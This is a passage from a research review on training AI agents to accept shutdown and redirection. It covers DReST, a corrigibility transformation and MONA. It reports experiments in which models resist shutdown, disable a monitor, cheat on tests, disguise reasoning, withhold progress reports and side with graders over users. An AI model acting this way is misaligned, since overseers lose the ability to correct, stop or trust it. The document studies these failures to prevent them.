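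GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to send raw records when comments argued for privacy, but almost never broke the instruction to protect the records. Violations increased most clearly over time when the researchers told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check to save time. It complied at first, but by the ninth step it was adding the check in every run, which a separate model classified as deliberate.

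Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, from privacy towards usefulness, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. The agents therefore had different values, and a stranger who could add comments to the code could exploit those values. The experiment covers only three models and small programs. The agents also saw more arguments as they completed more tasks, so the length of the work may not be the only cause of the increase.

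### Random errors and systematic errors

An agent can also fail in a different way each time, without moving towards any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random by running them at least 30 times on most questions. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. The model's "incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

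On coding tasks, each run scores 1 for every test it passes and 0 for every one it fails. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence on that test is therefore p. Suppose one agent always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while another passes each test half the time. Both pass half the tests on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

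Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Longer runs were more incoherent than shorter runs even on the same question, with about the same accuracy, though harder questions also take longer, which could explain part of the overall rise. Averaging the answers from several runs reduced the variance. The billing agent can't average several migrations of the same live database.

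Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that working longer automatically makes agents more consistent. However, they measured what agents did, not what goals they had. An agent that lacks a skill will fail the same test every time, even if it has no wrong goal. An agent that pursues a wrong goal but reaches it only half the time will look incoherent. They also measured only how models fail, whereas Soares's argument is about systems that reliably succeed.

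The tasks also had correct scoring rules. The researchers worry that when the training objective is wrong, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. Scoring a redirected episode by its original instruction is one such wrong objective, and a capable agent trained on it could consistently ignore redirections.

### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Several groups have given language models the economists' choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their results conflict:

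- *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do.
- *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models 1,000 dollars now or another amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.
- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not follow the regular pattern that discounting predicts.
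- Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, though their preferences varied with the context.

A low discount rate makes a model more patient but does not make it time-consistent. Suppose a model discounts hyperbolically with k at 0.004 per day, about a third of the human rate of 0.013 in the last of these studies, and can choose between 100 dollars in a year and 110 dollars 30 days after that. The two payments are now worth about 41 and 43 dollars to it, so it plans to wait for the 110. When the first payment comes due, the later one is worth 110/1.12, or about 98 dollars, so the model would reverse its plan and take the 100 if it measured the delay afresh.

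To observe a reversal, researchers have to offer the same pair of rewards at two distances in time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including hyperbolic discounting, and found each bias in at least some of the models. But a model may also repeat what it has read about human behaviour. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked why it had changed its choice explained how "humans tend to value" such rewards.

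Some models choose a reward that would arrive after their deadline, which is a mistake however much they discount the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A small Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading ones such as Claude and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

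*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test and comes closest of these experiments to testing conduct. At each of about 20 simulated minutes, a Gemini model could eat a marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. It waited to the end in 76 per cent of runs, and in about half of the others it ate the marshmallow at the first decision. Telling the model to play a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating each minute by 66. It almost always waited when the prompt gave it neither an age nor a level of craving, so the failures to wait reflect the role in the prompt more than any lasting impatience of its own.

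Other research gives little reason to expect an agent's stated choices to predict what it does hours into a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices fitted a stable ranking, which correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used to build it. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 77 per cent of the time.

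*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that preferences estimated from choice questions did not carry over to games, where the models gave almost no weight to other players' payoffs. Neither study was about time preference. A direct test would need to measure a model's stated patience and check whether it predicts the same model's behavior on long tasks.

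### Whether training is the cause

The newer models in the stock-trading test drift less than the older ones, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Comparing checkpoints of one model is more informative. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research did this with a capabilities-focused training run of the reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model did what it believed its grader would reward more often as training went on.

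The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the style minus the second's. If the first copy uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. A larger gap means that the model sides more with the grader.

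The gap grew from early to late checkpoints. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

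This is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can strengthen an agent's pursuit of a goal other than the user's. The researchers compared amounts of training, not episode lengths, so the result does not show that long episodes are responsible.

Training can also make good behaviour persist. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, mixing in a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one that had the same amount of training without this addition. Prompts designed to elicit harmful advice affected it less, while prompts for more helpful answers worked as well as before.

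The trained model also held up better when the researchers later trained it on bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether goals learned in one stage of training persist after the next. They trained small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to reach a different one. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They fitted one score to each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the pairs not used in the fitting. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even though training had never required them to choose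 between goals.

Agents continued to value features of their first goal after the second training stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing. A language model that learned to finish tasks before it learned to accept new instructions might similarly keep some of the earlier goal, although maze agents are weak evidence about language models. Every stage lasted three million steps, so the study doesn't show whether longer training makes a goal more persistent.

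### Whose goal the agent keeps

An agent can persist in what its user wants, in what it thinks the grader rewards or in values of its own. In an uninterrupted task these may all lead to the same work, but they predict different responses to a redirection:

| What the agent pursues | Response to "do it another way" | What could change the response |
|---|---|---|
| What the user currently wants | Switches to the new plan | Doubt about who sent the message |
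| What the grader rewards | Switches if it expects the new result to score, otherwise carries on | A different belief about the scoring |
| Its own values | Switches if the new plan fits those values, otherwise resists | An argument that appeals to those values |

An experimenter could separate the last two by combining the methods of Højmark and colleagues and Saebo and colleagues. One copy of the billing agent would learn from invented documents that graders update their checks after a redirection, and another would learn that graders keep the original checks. If only the first copy followed new instructions, the agent would be pursuing the grader's goal. The experimenter could then ask each copy to add a security check or to remove one, with both changes requiring the same amount of rework. If both copies agreed to add a check but refused to remove one, the agent would be acting on its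 own values.

Ordinary tests of corrigibility could miss an agent that pursues whatever the grader rewards. It would accept all redirections while it expected the test to reward it for doing so, but might stop accepting them once it believed that only the result of the original task counted.

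## Training methods that make a policy accept interruption

Compensating an agent for each interruption requires good estimates of what it would have scored without the interruption, and safely interruptible algorithms do not help once the agent can read the user's message. Researchers have therefore looked for training rewards that give an agent no reason to prevent interruptions, even if it has learned the wrong goal. Some proposals make the agent disregard how long it will run, others whether people will change its goal, and others everything beyond its next step.

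### Choosing an episode length at random

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) introduced a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens in an episode up to shutdown. DReST is meant to train an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The agent would prefer a good three-hour migration to a bad one, but would have no preference between any three-hour migration and any five-hour one, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run for two more hours.

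"Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. To train this pattern, developers have the agent attempt the same task many times in a row without any memory of earlier attempts. In attempt i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this episode length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in an episode of this length. The reward therefore falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

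In a gridworld used by Cullen and colleagues, the agent has two steps before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. Taking the best coin available at either length gives c/m = 1, so the first attempt earns 1 either way. With λ = 0.9, the second attempt earns 0.9^0.5 (about 0.95) if the agent repeats its choice of length and 0.9^−0.5 (about 1.05) if it changes. Over 32 attempts, an agent that always takes the larger coin earns about 15.9, while an agent that picks a length at random each time earns about 32.7 on average.

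Alternating would earn slightly more, about 32.9, but the agent cannot alternate because it does not know what it did last time. Like the absent-minded driver, it has to use the same rule on every attempt, and the best such rule is to choose at random.

### Ignoring the odds of being stopped

Outside a gridworld, an agent usually affects its episode length only indirectly, through actions that make an early stop more or less likely. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences follows a rule that Cullen and colleagues call Neutrality+. For each action, the agent works out what the action would be worth if the episode had each possible length, then adds up those values. It picks the action with the highest sum, ignoring how the action changes the odds of each length.

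Suppose the billing agent's user can either stop it after three hours or let it run for five. If the agent sends honest progress reports, the user stops it half the time. If it withholds them, the user stops it one time in ten, but its work is slightly worse because the user cannot answer its questions.

| Action | Value if stopped at three hours | Value if it runs for five | Sum | Average score |
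|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reports | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Withhold reports | 0.28 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

An agent that maximises its average score withholds the reports, whereas an agent that follows Neutrality+ sends them.

Hudson objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the user orders a stop, and the order has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Tidying up the database is worth 0.3 if the stop works and 0.5 if it fails. Starting another batch of records is worth 0.1 if the stop works and 0.9 if it fails. The agent adds the two values for each action without weighting them by probability, which gives 0.8 for tidying up and 1.0 for starting another batch. It therefore starts another batch and almost certainly leaves the database untidy.

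Cullen and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they note that the agent need not treat all lengths as equally likely. Developers could scale down the values for some lengths. If a failed stop counted a tenth as much, tidying up would be worth 0.35 and the extra batch 0.19. But the agent must not adjust these weights to the actual odds, because it would then have a reason to change the odds again. A weight that suits one situation may therefore be wrong in another.

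Neutrality about episode length also does not protect against resistance to a change of method. Such a change need not affect when the episode ends, and the agent still has preferences between episodes of the same length. If it prefers a five-hour migration with the original tool to a five-hour migration with another, it has a reason to block a message telling it to switch.

### What DReST agents have learned so far

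In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported training agents with DReST and testing them on unseen tasks. "Usefulness" is the average fraction of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the episode length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how random an agent's choice of length is, from 0 if it always picks the same length to 1 if it picks two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, DReST |
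|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The paper's results table gives 0.74 rather than 0.75 for A2C. Every agent trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0. A2C and PPO are both policy-gradient methods, so DReST can work with the kind of algorithm that developers use for language models. A2C is also the algorithm that learned to disable the off switch in Leike and colleagues' test.

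A neutrality of 0.75 still allows quite uneven choices, since an agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time would get that score. The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents had higher usefulness on new gridworlds, because agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the gridworlds used in training. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts.

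For each test question, the language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read a description of two coins and a button and chose one of five options. It did not move through a gridworld. On 1,000 questions, it chose the best long episode 436 times and the best short one 564 times. A small model can therefore learn to choose at random between two good answers. An agent on a long task makes hundreds of decisions that affect when its user will stop it, and staying neutral throughout is much harder.

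The researchers also gave both models 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer to get more reward. The model with ordinary training did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. But each question had only two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

Later tests by the same team make that explanation less likely. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models and offered them ways to delay shutdown that raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. The average probability of choosing to delay fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. But the second model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

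### The price of not wanting more time

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that DReST can make an agent perform arbitrarily badly. If the coin at the end of the long episode were worth 400 instead of 4, a fully neutral agent would still take the short episode half the time and average 201, while an ordinary agent would get 400. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with the best result for the episode length it chose.

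Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense too, because they would act as if they could not affect when shutdown comes. This defence works best when people control the length of the episode. A billing agent that cannot extend its own session is almost as useful if it has no reason to try. It becomes less useful if it could finish the job by asking the user for another hour but has no reason to ask.

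Developers would also have to measure length up to shutdown. If they measured it up to when the agent declares its work finished, DReST would reward the agent for finishing at random times.

### Whether incomplete preferences last

An agent that was indifferent between a short episode worth 2 and a long one worth 2 would prefer a long one worth 4 to either. A DReST agent has no preference between the short episode and either long one, so its preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. Economists have long worried that a series of choices can lead such an agent to an outcome it likes less than the one it started with.

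Suppose the agent is heading for a long episode worth 4. It can swap this for a short episode worth 2, and if it does, it can then swap that for a long episode worth 2. It has no preference about either swap, so it accepts each offer half the time. A quarter of the time, it ends up with the long episode worth 2, although it prefers the long episode worth 4.

One remedy is for the agent to remember what it has passed up, so that earlier choices affect later ones, as they do under a resolute policy. If it refuses any long episode worth less than the one it gave up, it ends with the long episode worth 4 half the time and the short one half the time. It then gets all the value available at each length and stays neutral between lengths. An agent that accepts both swaps half the time gets only 87.5 per cent of the available value. DReST therefore rewards the agent for remembering, and creates no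 pressure to rank the lengths. Ranking all the options would be another remedy, but it would make the preferences complete and bring back the incentive to extend episodes.

Ordinary training is a greater threat to incomplete preferences. If developers trained the agent with DReST and then rewarded it for total coin value, it would earn 4 by always taking the long episode and an average of 3 by choosing at random. Each update would favour the long episode, so the agent would gradually lose its neutrality. Developers would probably have to keep DReST in every later stage of training that lets the agent affect its own episode length. Cullen and colleagues' main experiments include neither a series of swaps nor ordinary training after DReST.

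### Scoring actions as if updates would be refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes how an agent values each action, and it covers new goals as well as shutdown. The version that Hudson presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 claims to work for almost any goal without reducing performance. The agent first gets the ability to refuse an update at no cost, where an update is a shutdown or a change of goal sent through an approved channel. Its new reward for action a in situation s is then

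Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, or Q(s, a, refuse) if it does not

where Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward that the original goal would be expected to bring if the agent took the action and refused any update, and δ is a small bonus. The agent's discount factor is set to zero, so it looks only at this one reward. It still takes account of distant results, because the prediction Q includes them.

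Suppose an AI earns 10 for finishing a task, there is an even chance of a request to stop, and unplugging the off-switch beforehand lowers its reward by 1. If δ is 1, the transformation changes the rewards as follows:

| Action | Original expected reward | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
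| Unplug the switch, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under the transformed goal, the AI does best by leaving the switch alone and stopping when asked. Unplugging the switch would waste effort because the AI could simply refuse to stop.

The transformed agent also has no reason to provoke a shutdown. Under simple compensation, an agent can benefit from building an arm to press its own stop button. The transformed agent would gain nothing from this, because its reward is calculated as if it will refuse the request.

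### When the predictions are wrong

In the unplugging example, suppose the AI predicts 8.5 instead of 10 for leaving the switch and refusing requests. Leaving the switch and accepting requests then earns 9.5 and unplugging earns 10, so the AI again has an incentive to unplug. The AI could plausibly make this error if it has mostly seen requests succeed, because it would have little experience of what happens after a refusal. If blocking a message lowered the billing agent's score by only 0.05, errors as large as those of the critic in *Hista and Numca* could easily hide that difference.

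Hudson suggests letting some requests have no effect during training even when the agent accepts them, so that the agent can learn how much reward it would have received by continuing. Developers would want to do this in a simulation, where an agent that keeps going cannot damage anything. Hudson also notes that the transformation does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so takes no effort, so developers have to design the update channel to make disrupting it take at least some effort.

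The transformation gives the agent no reason to prepare for a change of plan. The agent makes predictions as if every update will fail, so hourly copies of the billing project have no value to it if their only use is to make a new instruction easier to follow. Hudson proposes including such precautions in the original goal. An extended version of the transformation also discourages the agent from creating other agents that would resist updates, but it assumes that developers already have a list of the actions that would create such agents.

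### Gridworlds and a prompt

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles on the way to its goal, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. One tile sent its request through an approved channel, and the agent could accept or refuse it. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile, which did not use that channel. With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, close to the ideal 90 per cent. Agents with standard training accepted it in 6 per cent.

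Hudson also tried the idea on three large language models, without training them. The prompt told the models to cheat on the tests for coding problems that they could not pass otherwise. A monitor read their reasoning, and the prompt said their code would not run if the monitor caught them. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1 per cent, while the rate of cheating stayed at about 90 per cent. Attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none.

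The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so much of the effect may come from the models simply following an instruction. The models also stopped disguising their reasoning, which is more informative because the prompt did not explicitly forbid it. This work did not test whether training a language model on the transformed reward would have the same effect, or whether the effect would last for hours.

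### Approval in place of results

In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed another approach, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). After each step, an overseer rates how promising the step looks for the task as a whole. The training algorithm rewards the step for its immediate result and this rating, but not for anything that happens later. According to Hudson, MONA differs from the corrigibility transformation mainly in using a human's prediction of an action's value instead of the AI's own.

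If the billing agent withholds its progress report in the second hour, the user is less likely to step in, and the original migration is more likely to pass its tests. Ordinary outcome-based training then reinforces withholding the report, along with everything else the agent did in the successful attempt. Under MONA, the later success doesn't affect the reward for that step, so the agent wouldn't learn to withhold reports unless the overseer approved of doing so at the time.

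In one experiment, a gridworld agent earns reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box at the hole. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then deliver more. MONA did not, because blocking the camera pays off only at a later step. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this.

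The agents trained with MONA earned less reward from the flawed scoring, as intended. On a task with a correct score, the same restriction can do harm. In the migration example, the fast tool succeeds 78 per cent of the time if the agent switches after a bad trial run, compared with 72 per cent for the slow tool. An overseer who assumed that the agent would never switch would estimate the fast tool's success rate at 69 per cent and approve the slow one. The agent's success rate would then be 6 percentage points lower, and it would never discover the better plan, because the final result does not affect the reward for its first step.

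An overseer could recover some of the loss by learning from past attempts which early steps tend to lead to success. But if the agent had often skipped reports in successful attempts, an overseer who judged steps by success alone would start to approve of skipping them. MONA also still allows manipulation within a single step, because a misleading progress report can earn the overseer's approval immediately.

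### Practising interruptions

The most direct approach is to interrupt the agent during training and score how well it follows the new instruction. Thorstad illustrates the intended behaviour with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. An agent can likewise prefer to finish a migration unless its user says otherwise. But an agent that obeys every instruction it receives may still learn to act where its user can't interrupt it, as a dog may learn to eat out of earshot, so developers also need to check what the agent does before an instruction arrives.

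Forcing agents to obey a shutdown request can lead them to disable it. In Hudson's gridworlds, agents that could not refuse the approved shutdown request pressed the button that disabled it in 62 per cent of runs when both tiles were active, and in 80 per cent when only the approved tile was active. Even agents given a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, accepted it in only about 9 per cent of runs.

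This was a hard test for a simple reward, because all the agents had first practised reaching the goal while refusing requests, and training may have been too short to undo that. The transformed reward also gives its bonus for every action on which the agent is willing to accept an update, whereas the simple reward comes only when a shutdown happens. Some of the transformation's advantage may therefore come from more frequent feedback.

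A second gridworld tested a change of goal. Agents earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Agents with standard training refused almost all updates. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. In a typical test where fruit was plentiful, they picked about 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. They also picked a third fewer ripe fruits.

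A large reward for accepting updates worked much better here. When fruit was plentiful, agents with this reward accepted an update in 96 per cent of tests, close to the 98 per cent for the corrigibility transformation. When fruit was scarce, they accepted in 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the transformation. According to the paper's main text, agents with the large reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update, but according to the appendix they did not. That behaviour would be another case of an agent provoking a change because the change earns a large reward.

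### From short practice to long tasks

The fruit agents trained in episodes of up to 8 steps, and what they learned carried over to test runs of 32 steps, four times as long. But each step was much the same small problem, whereas accepting a change late in a database migration is more disruptive than accepting one early. The agents also received a fixed bonus for accepting an update and were not scored on the new goal.

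Chen and colleagues' method and GitHarness both helped language models follow changed instructions, but neither trained a model that could affect whether a change arrived. So their results do not show that an agent that accepts changes in short conversations would also let its user make them during a task lasting several hours.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a trained agent would accept shutdown in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramár, whose argument Thorstad examines, assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training. If a goal favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training equally well. With little discounting of future rewards, this second goal favours carrying on. The more such states there are,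 the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

Thorstad replies that a model is not equally likely to learn every goal that fits its training. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. This is a good objection, but it leaves open which general lesson a model would draw from short episodes. "The user may change the task at any time" and "accept changes while little work is at stake" fit those episodes equally well. Only episodes with changes that come late, when much work is at stake, would separate them.

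Thorstad also doubts that costly training methods are necessary. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models solving a series of mathematics problems learned that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. Three of the thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in 0 per cent, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear instructions are easy to give and evidently worth giving, but they do not change what training rewards, so they are less reassuring for an agent that has learned to stop such instructions from reaching it.

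### Persistence without resistance

An agent that gives up easily is easy to interrupt, so a training method is useful only if the agent still works through obstacles when nobody wants it to stop.

| Method | Does the agent still work towards distant results? | Does it still gain by preventing a stop? | Does it still gain by preventing a new instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReST | Yes, but it does not seek more time | No, if it is fully neutral | Yes, if the length stays the same |
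| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | No, if predictions are accurate and prevention costs something | No, under the same conditions |
| MONA | As far as the overseer can judge them | Only through steps the overseer approves | Only through steps the overseer approves |
| Interruptions in training, new instruction scored | Yes | Depends on the score for stopping | Yes, if the new task is hard enough and prevention is cheap |

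In theory, the corrigibility transformation comes closest to keeping useful persistence while removing resistance to both kinds of change. It also has the least evidence from language models, because Hudson tested it on them only through prompts. DReST has changed the behaviour of trained language models, but only in multiple-choice questions about length. MONA is easier to apply to existing agents when overseers understand the work well, but it loses more performance on tasks where the agent can see further ahead than they can.

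Unlike the other methods, scoring the new instruction rewards preparations such as the hourly copies of the billing project. Developers could combine this method with the corrigibility transformation by adding the value of a clean, recent copy to the original goal. The agent would then keep copies even though it makes its predictions as if nobody will change the plan, and it would still have no reason to delay the message containing the new instruction.
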